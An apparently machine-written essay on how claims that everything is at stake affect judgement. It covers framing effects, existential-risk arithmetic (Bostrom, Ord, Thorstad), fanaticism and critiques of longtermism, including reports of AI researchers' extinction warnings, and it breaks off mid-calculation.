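# Stakes framing and existential risk: how the claim that everything is at stake affects judgement and choice

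## What it means to say that everything is at stake

Stakes framing means presenting an issue mainly in terms of how much could be lost, which can go as far as claiming that everything is at stake. Scientists have spoken this way about nuclear war, members of parliament about the climate, and the heads of AI companies about the technology they build. The stakes of a decision are how much would be lost or gained depending on what people do. They don't depend on how likely the loss is, just as a house is worth the same whether it stands in a dry forest or beside a fire station. Stakes framing becomes emergency framing when a speaker adds a deadline, saying that the loss is near and that normal procedure is too slow.

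The largest stakes that anyone claims are those of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of what humanity could become. This includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The exact definition is disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates and finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. For example, it is unsettled whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by the prospects at the time. If a war killed nine people in ten and the survivors, against long odds, rebuilt everything within a thousand years, it would be an existential catastrophe judged by the prospects on the day after the war, but not judged by the outcome. Public warnings mostly avoid this difficulty by referring to extinction, the least disputed case.

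### Changing the words and choosing the facts

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing. A speaker can put the same fact in different but logically equivalent words, such as 5 per cent unemployment or 95 per cent employment. Or a speaker can stress some relevant considerations over others, as when one newspaper treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another treats it as a matter of public safety. Researchers now usually call these equivalence frames and emphasis frames.

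The classic equivalence experiment is the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States faced a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, while under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose B.

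The problem also serves to explain expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Counted in lives saved, the programmes come out level:

Programme A: 1 × 200 = 200

Programme B: 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200

A person may sensibly prefer either the sure thing or the gamble. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) describes risk aversion as "a taste, not an error". But it is hard to defend a preference that flips when the same outcome is described as "400 die" instead of "200 saved".

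The flip is real, but smaller than the original experiment suggested. Gaines reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment, they found an effect roughly 53 to 67 per cent as large as the original. In autumn 2020 he gave 1,000 Americans a version about Covid restrictions and found a gap of only about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic did find the effect. Critics had suspected that the original result came from incomplete wording, since "200 will be saved" does not mention the 400 who will not. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, tested this on 1,697 people. Mismatched descriptions explained part of the effect, but some of it remained among the 477 participants who chose between fully described options.

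A warning of extinction can use an equivalence frame. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is also a 90 per cent chance that it does not, but the two sound very different. Most stakes framing, however, works by emphasis. The speaker stresses the size of the possible loss over everything else that bears on the decision. This is not dishonest in itself, since nobody can mention everything, but the hearer has to work out what was left out.

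Framing has a limited influence on people. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small when people heard competing frames, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

Listeners also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of frame. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, notes that this happens even when the wordings are logically equivalent. For example, a politician who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, has probably told the audience which side he is on. Claims about survival plausibly have a similar effect. A person who hears that everything is at stake will naturally tend to assume, perhaps quite wrongly, that the danger is fairly likely and that the speaker's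 remedy would help, because the speaker would otherwise have little reason to mention the danger.

### Five statements in one

The sentence "everything is at stake, so we must do this" bundles together five statements, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

1. The loss would be as large as the speaker says.
2. The loss is as likely as the speaker implies.
3. The proposed action would make it less likely, by enough to matter.
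4. The action has to happen by a certain time.
5. No alternative would do as well at a lower cost.

Suppose a health minister asks parliament to pass a bill tonight that would let officials detain suspected carriers of a disease without a court order. The minister presents good evidence that an engineered virus could kill billions of people, then calls the vote. Even if everything in the speech is accurate, the minister has not said how probable such a virus is, whether detention would contain it, why the vote cannot wait for a committee to read the bill, or whether quarantine under a judge's supervision would work as well. A member who votes yes because billions might die has assumed answers to all four questions.

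An expected value calculation combines these statements. Write *L* for the size of the loss and *d* for the amount by which an action lowers its probability. The action is then worth *L* × *d*, minus any expense or harm it causes. If *L* is eight billion lives and *d* is one percentage point, the action saves 80 million lives in expectation. The value of *d* cannot exceed the probability of the loss. A claim that there is a deadline means only that delay would reduce *d*, which may or may not be true. If a cheaper measure would achieve nearly the same reduction, only the extra reduction counts in favour of the more expensive one.

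The sign of *d* matters as much as its size. Some measures make a catastrophe more likely, and if this one raises the probability by a percentage point, the same arithmetic gives 80 million lives lost. The risk that measures taken against a catastrophe do more harm than good is called response risk. Proof that the loss would be enormous makes it more important to be right about the action, but does not help determine whether the action makes the catastrophe more or less likely.

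Sceptics can make the same mistake. They may show that a deadline was invented and conclude that the loss is small, or show that a proposed law would fail and conclude that the danger is unlikely.

### Claims of this kind since 1955

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, issued on 9 July 1955 and signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The text kept by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that grew out of the manifesto, covers the five statements unusually fully. It distinguishes universal death from the destruction of London, New York and Moscow, from which the world might recover in a few centuries. It also acknowledges that none of the experts "will say that the worst results are certain". It considers the alternative of banning the weapons while keeping war, but calls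 that hope "illusory" because both sides would start making bombs again once fighting began. It therefore concludes that humanity must either renounce war or end itself.

That last step now looks the weakest. States have kept fighting wars for seventy-one years without a nuclear exchange, so the manifesto's choice left out at least one possible course. Survival so far does not show whether that course was safe or states were merely lucky.

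The climate declarations of 2019 centred on a deadline. On 1 May the British House of Commons declared "an environment and climate emergency". The motion, recorded in Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), cited the United Nations climate science panel's finding that the world would need to cut emissions by around 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 to avoid warming of more than 1.5°C. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, moved the motion and spoke of "irreversible destruction of the environment within the lifetimes of Members", in a speech published by the site Labour Hub as *Rapid and Dramatic Action on Climate Change is Needed Now* (2019). The panel had tied 2030 to a temperature target, but people who heard the date alongside Corbyn's speech could easily have taken it as the point after which nothing would help.

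In 2019 the House of Commons and the European Parliament each declared a climate emergency without taking any emergency powers. The Commons approved its motion without a division, according to the UK Parliament's summary, *The most important issue of our time*, and DW's *British Parliament declares 'climate emergency'* (2019) notes that the motion did not bind the government. The European Parliament passed its declaration on 28 November by 429 votes to 225, with 19 abstentions, and the World Economic Forum's *European Parliament declares symbolic 'climate emergency' ahead of summit* (2019) calls that vote symbolic.

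Warnings about AI reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement names the possible loss and ranks its importance, but gives no probability or date and proposes no particular action. That is probably why people who were building the technology could sign it as well as people who wanted it stopped.

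In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The title asserts both the size of the loss and that it is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. The book argues for an international halt.

The warnings of September 2026 came from current and former employees of AI companies. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI firms had signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time", as CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen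 (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

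Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from those three days by nine current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hubinger's post had already drawn 40 million views. *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that by 12 September Joe Benton, a former manager on Anthropic's safety staff, had joined them by calling for independent safeguards.

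The posts agree on what could be lost but differ on how likely the loss is and when it might come. Coxon says it "could" happen by about 2030 but gives no probability. Hubinger gives a probability, but for the period up to 2036. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, only that there were several ways for things to go badly. People who agree that the stakes are this high also disagree about what to do. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) relays Coxon's account that staff at Anthropic understand the danger well and race anyway, because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the opposite conclusion, that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious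 the stakes are.

Critics replied that the companies were talking up their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. The charge had some force because Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, answered that he would give up his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. A financial motive would be relevant to whether the speakers meant what they said, but it would not change the size of the danger. Hubinger's figure was not an outlier. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question specified loss of control over AI. But surveys and posts are evidence of what informed people believe, and VandeHei and Allen, who urge readers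 to take the warnings seriously, concede that these warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

Specific proposals came later. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

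### Three views of such claims

People who accept that a catastrophe is possible still disagree about how this should affect their choices. Some hold that when the possible loss is vast enough, even a small reduction in its probability outweighs almost anything else. Others think it is dangerous to claim that everything is at stake, because people who believe this, or profess to, will excuse lies, coercion or violence that they would otherwise condemn. A third view is that high stakes justify great effort but leave moral and legal limits in place, so that nobody may kill an innocent person or set aside the law merely because survival is at stake.

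People who think the size of the stakes should decide what we do have to say how to act when the probabilities are tiny or guessed. They also have to say how to tell whether an action lowers the risk, when people cite the same stakes as a reason both to race and to stop. The worry that high stakes will be treated as a licence to break rules rests on claims about behaviour that evidence can check: whether people reason worse and accept rule-breaking more readily when more is at stake, how warnings of extinction affect people who hear them, and how governments and individuals have acted when they believed that survival was in question. Defenders of fixed limits have to say whether any harm is large enough to override those limits, a question that no experiment will settle.

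## The view that the size of the stakes should decide

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

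Parfit's judgement depends on counting future lives as well as deaths. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes only 80 million more. But survivors of the first war could have children and rebuild, and Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that their descendants could go on living on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. A war that kills everyone would prevent all of those lives.

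People who give no weight to future lives can still think extinction terrible, since it would kill everyone now alive. Others argue from what we owe the past. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and on this argument a generation that let humanity end would betray everyone who had built something for it to inherit. These are good reasons to put extinction among the gravest dangers, but defenders of the view have mostly relied on the number of people who might live in the future to justify ranking it above all other problems combined.

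### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this thought into a rule, which he called maxipok, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Under this rule, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had argued in an earlier essay, described in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk.

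Suppose one policy would double the world's income but slightly raise the risk of extinction, and another would do neither. The second is better under maxipok, because a poor world can grow rich later if it survives, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and only for the impartial good, so it does not cover what people owe to their families or whether moral constraints limit how they may pursue safety.

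Some philosophers who care just as much about the distant future reject the rule. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, imagine that the world's governments could merge into one strong government, which would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the whole of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without this government is worth 100, the expected values are:

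Status quo: 0.99 × 100 = 99

World government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the world government even though leaving things alone has the higher expected value. Maxipok is a good guide only when nearly all the difference in value lies between catastrophe and every other outcome. If the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, a person can take the stakes entirely seriously and still reject some measures that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. This matters for proposals such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom himself later discussed.

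### Ord's estimate and the argument from candour

Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, compared with about one in a hundred in the twentieth. He thinks that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that humanity cannot survive many centuries at this level of risk. He asks for less than maxipok might suggest. He writes that safeguarding humanity should be "a central priority", but that people need not drop everything else they hold dear.

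Ord gives a number because words are too vague. He points out that "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. This bears on a simpler reason for talking about extinction, the argument from candour: people who believe a danger is real mislead others when they understate it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a dam will burst and drown the town below. If she tells the council only that the dam "faces some challenges", she has said nothing false, but the councillors cannot sensibly decide whether to pay for repairs. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, but speaks in public only about biased hiring software, does much the same. His estimate may be badly wrong, and others can correct it only if he shares it.

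Being candid also means not exaggerating. Ord thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He warns that treating this as the chance of humanity's end would be "a large and needless exaggeration", because such a war might well have left survivors who could rebuild. An honest speaker therefore has to say how much people could lose, but also how likely the catastrophe is, how sure he is of that figure and whether he knows of anything that would help.

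The argument from candour fits awkwardly with the idea that the stakes should decide everything. Someone who cared only about reducing a danger would overstate it if that helped to reduce it. The duty to be candid comes from ordinary honesty, and it applies however large or small the danger is.

### A hundred million lives from a tiny change

Bostrom's best-known calculation in the 2013 paper starts from an assumption he considered cautious, that a billion people will be alive on Earth at any one time for another billion years and that each will live for a hundred years.

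10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ years of life

10¹⁸ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that somebody lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability far too small to measure. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from dying of malaria. At that price, saving a hundred million lives would cost $500 billion. Bostrom's figure leaves out space travel and digital minds. Other philosophers have estimated that a humanity spread across the Milky Way could number 10³⁶ lives. With that figure, almost any conceivable reduction in risk would outweigh everything else a person could do.

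The calculation treats bringing a happy person into existence as being as good as saving one, which many philosophers deny. Thorstad grants this for the sake of argument and objects to the mathematics instead. Multiplying by all 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, will survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that Ord and others estimate for this century. Bostrom's change is tiny only if nearly all the later centuries are already almost perfectly safe, and people alive today have little control over how safe those centuries are.

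### Why high risk can lower the value of prevention

Most people assume that the likelier extinction is, the more important it must be to prevent it. In an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this is often backwards. He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. After extinction there is no further value. The expected value of the future is then:

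*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 per cent, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, it comes to nearly a thousand centuries' worth.

Suppose that people now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries that may follow, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth:

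*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The answer does not depend on the size of the risk. If *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the risk this century falls from 20 to 18 per cent, so the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth *v*/0.2, or 5*v*, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If *r* is only 0.02, the same 10 per cent cut raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the cut is again worth 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth no more than *v*, the value of a single century of human life.

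With a billion people living a hundred years each, a century holds 10⁹ lives. If existential risk is 20 per cent in every century, surviving this one is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 lives in expectation, instead of the hundred million in Bostrom's example. By GiveWell's estimate, $250,000 worth of bed nets would save as many.

When the risk is high, there is more danger to remove, but the people who escape it will probably not last long. In the simple model these two effects cancel exactly, unless people cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20 per cent, so the same cut is worth a hundred times less on the pessimist's estimate. Removing a tenth of a point is probably easier when there are twenty points to remove, but allowing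 for this only brings the value back to *fv*, which is the same whether the risk is high or low.

*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth has ten times the value of the first, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 500*v* when it is 0.02 per cent. Even if people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain at 20 per cent risk would be only five-ninths of *v*. Both models give large values only when the risk per century is low, as optimists about survival believe it is.

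The correction can change practical advice. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In the original estimate's most favourable case, the programme costs about 13 cents for each year of life it saves. The cost rises to $50 if humanity also faces other dangers that bring its total risk to 20 per cent a century, and to $250 if the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Thorstad adds that birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and that some demographers expect only twenty or thirty billion more people ever to be born if this continues. His models show that even if the future could be vast and the danger is great, it takes a further assumption about what happens later to conclude that prevention is worth more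 than anything else. They do not show that preventing extinction is unimportant, and he accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

### A dangerous period that ends

Proponents usually also assume that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Ord agrees, and compares the present to a narrow path along a cliff. If humanity gets through this period and the risk then falls steeply, surviving this century opens up a very long future after all.

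Thorstad also calculates what a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20 per cent in each dangerous century and then drops permanently. The table shows the results.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

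A cut in existential risk becomes very valuable only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for her to spend almost everything on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the days he has.

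Ord's argument that such high risk cannot last shows that the risk must fall if people are to survive for long, but not that it will fall. *High risk, low reward* considers several reasons to expect a fall and finds them weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but do not explain how wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

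He sets aside, as too complicated for the paper, the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage all the other risks. Many people who now warn about AI expect something like this, with a single transition within decades that goes either very well or very badly. If there is just one dangerous century and the risk afterwards is 1 in 10,000, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 200*v* by the formula behind the table. But a single power in permanent control is close to the world government that MacAskill and Assadi imagine, and the future it protected might be worth much less.

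Other critics think that Thorstad assumes too much risk even in his safe futures. A comment on the online version of his argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and that engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and computers by larger factors than his models require. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a similar model, calculates that a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would leave a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years. Assuming such a rate for ever is practically the same as assuming that no advanced civilisation can last.

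The most damaging reply to Thorstad concerns uncertainty. Nobody knows what the risk will be in a thousand years, so a sensible person will give some weight to several possibilities. A comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* draws on work by the climate economist Martin Weitzman to argue that the lowest plausible rate then dominates in the long run. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk will stay at 20 per cent for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 1 in 10,000 after two centuries. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth:

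0.9 × 0.1*v* + 0.1 × 160*v* ≈ 16*v*

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the person thinks unlikely. Thorstad's result therefore does not refute the view that the stakes should decide, unless one is almost certain that lasting safety is out of reach. But it does make much of the case for that view depend on a future that may well never happen. The smaller the chance of that future, the more the case depends on how people should treat small chances of enormous gains.

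### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Bostrom described the problem in a dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal does not believe him. But if Pascal puts the chance that the man is honest at one in a trillion, the mugger only has to promise something worth more than a trillion wallets. For any probability above zero, there is a promise large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

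The principle underlying this view, which decision theorists call fanaticism, is that any sure good is worth giving up for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A donation of $2,000 to one will certainly save a person from malaria. The other charity studies whether an exotic form of matter could one day support infinitely many happy minds, and the chance that the donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Expected value theory favours the research. Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson says that his own intuition is against it too.

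He nevertheless defends the principle, arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. Suppose someone prefers a modest sure good to a tiny chance of a vast one. Whichever she chooses, the total value of the world also includes everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which historians know little. If her uncertainty about the value of those events is spread widely enough, the risky option has at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching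 some. Under almost every theory of rational choice, she must then take the risk. Yet if archaeologists told her exactly how good or bad life there had been, she would go back to the safe option, whatever they had found. Wilkinson finds it more absurd than fanaticism that she must take the risk even though she knows in advance that learning more would change her mind.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices leads to the same result. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each swap multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she dies that night holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰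 years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

Each swap seemed worthwhile, but together they led to a disastrous result. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must have one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical, one should take the final ticket. On a timid theory, one should refuse one of the swaps, which means that someone may turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to accept that every swap can be an improvement even though the final ticket is no better than the original.

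A person can be timid by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, or by holding that value has an upper limit, so that beyond a certain point extra years or people add almost nothing. A threshold means that two nearly equal probabilities can be treated very differently because they fall on either side of an arbitrary line. A limit on value is hard to believe when applied to suffering, since the billionth year of torture seems as bad as the first.

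Philosophers have not settled the matter. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. He finds neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. So it would be rash either to dismiss the case for preventing extinction merely because it involves small probabilities or to call someone irrational for refusing to be moved by them.

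Fanaticism would not reliably support efforts to prevent extinction, because it favours whichever project offers the largest conceivable payoff. Ordinary work on pandemics or AI safety would lose to research on creating infinitely many happy minds. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories have this problem because they rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite good.

### When the probability is not tiny

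Many people who worry about AI reply that the charge of fanaticism does not apply to them. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10. Ord's figure for all existential risks is higher still. Nobody calls it fanatical to respond to a danger of that size, and people buy fire insurance against far smaller ones.

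The value of an action depends on *d*, the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe. The reply is right about the danger, but *d* can be tiny even when the danger is great. A country that enforced an effective safety law might lower the risk by a percentage point, while a voter who helped elect the government that passed it might have changed the risk by one part in a billion.

Even so, small values of *d* need not lead to Pascal's mugging. Eight billion people are alive now, so if one researcher's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save 80. Similarly small chances lead people to wear seat belts and vote. The calculation doesn't depend on a billion-year future or a theory of infinite value, and Thorstad's objection doesn't apply because it counts only people who are already alive.

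A case built this way supports a lot of spending and effort, but the size of the stakes no longer settles every question. Eight billion lives is a finite number, so a measure that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save eight people in expectation, and an ordinary health programme could easily save more. If a measure might also raise the risk, those eight billion lives also have to be counted as a possible loss.

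## The view that such claims license extreme measures

The philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people should judge acts by their results, thinks governments should do far more to prevent extinction. But in *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned that seeing today's problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing" while "justifying almost anything" that improves humanity's odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth.

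Neglecting smaller problems and justifying extreme measures are separate dangers. A donor who thinks malaria is a small problem compared with the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives may move her money from bed nets to pandemic research. She would also have to believe that whatever serves the larger goal is permissible before she lied or killed for it.

Common Dreams (2021) republished the whole essay, in which Singer recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He does not suggest that anyone now writing about extinction would condone atrocities, but Marx did not foresee a reign of terror in his name either. Singer wants people to prefer measures that also help those alive now, such as education and relief from poverty, because these will have been worth doing even if the present turns out not to be decisive. He does not object to large budgets. Ord has suggested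 that the world spend 1 per cent of its output on reducing the risk of extinction, a thousand times what he thought governments were spending in 2020. Singer (2024) comments in *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* that it would be hard to call this too much.

Singer credits the point to Émile Torres (then writing as Phil Torres), who puts it much more harshly. Torres once published a book in support of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but in *Against longtermism* calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argues that people who believe the stakes are this high may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. As evidence, Torres reports that three colleagues backed out of joint work under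 pressure from longtermists after Torres published a critique.

A commenter disputed this account in *Phil Torres' article*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many longtermists), saying he had seen nothing of the kind. In a smaller, public incident, one reader of a rebuttal to Torres advised against publishing it in a magazine because it might send more people to the original essay. Another reader objected that hiding criticism because of the enormous stakes was the logic Torres had attacked. The first reader replied that she only wanted a fairer article for a general audience.

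Avital Balwit replied in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) that Torres quotes selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out his next sentence, which suggests that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres pointed out that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran. That connection is a reason to check her quotations, and the missing sentence does soften the passage. But it does not refute the charge of neglect, because Bostrom also warned philanthropists against frittering away money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

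Balwit replies that an autocrat could use almost any ideology as cover for extreme measures. The fact that somebody can misuse a premise does not make it false. For example, officials have used the fear of contagion to persecute foreigners, but germs still cause disease. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the risk of misuse that extinction matters less than people say. Singer, however, is predicting what some believers or their successors will do, and they could do it even if the belief is true. Balwit accepts that it is an open question whether longtermism lends itself to atrocity more than other ideologies do.

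She also points out that longtermists work to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that many give regularly to charity, and that a good number are vegetarians out of concern for animals. A commenter in the forum discussion adds that this work is worth doing for the sake of people alive today, so the terrible trade-offs that philosophers imagine hardly ever come up. If one did, he suspects most longtermists would refuse to follow the argument that far. This is strong evidence against the suggestion that the believers are dangerous as a group. But the good conduct of several thousand researchers and donors is little evidence of what a head of government who picks up their argument, or one desperate person, would do.

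### A one-in-a-million plot

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of new technology, imagined a case in a 2016 book in which the head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The man has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. A president who has taken Bostrom's argument to heart and works through the arithmetic may decide to kill every person in Germany with a full nuclear assault. A commenter reproduces the passage in *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?*, a forum discussion of a paper by Torres.

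Germany has about 83 million people. The value of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction depends on whom the president counts:

People alive today: 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 lives

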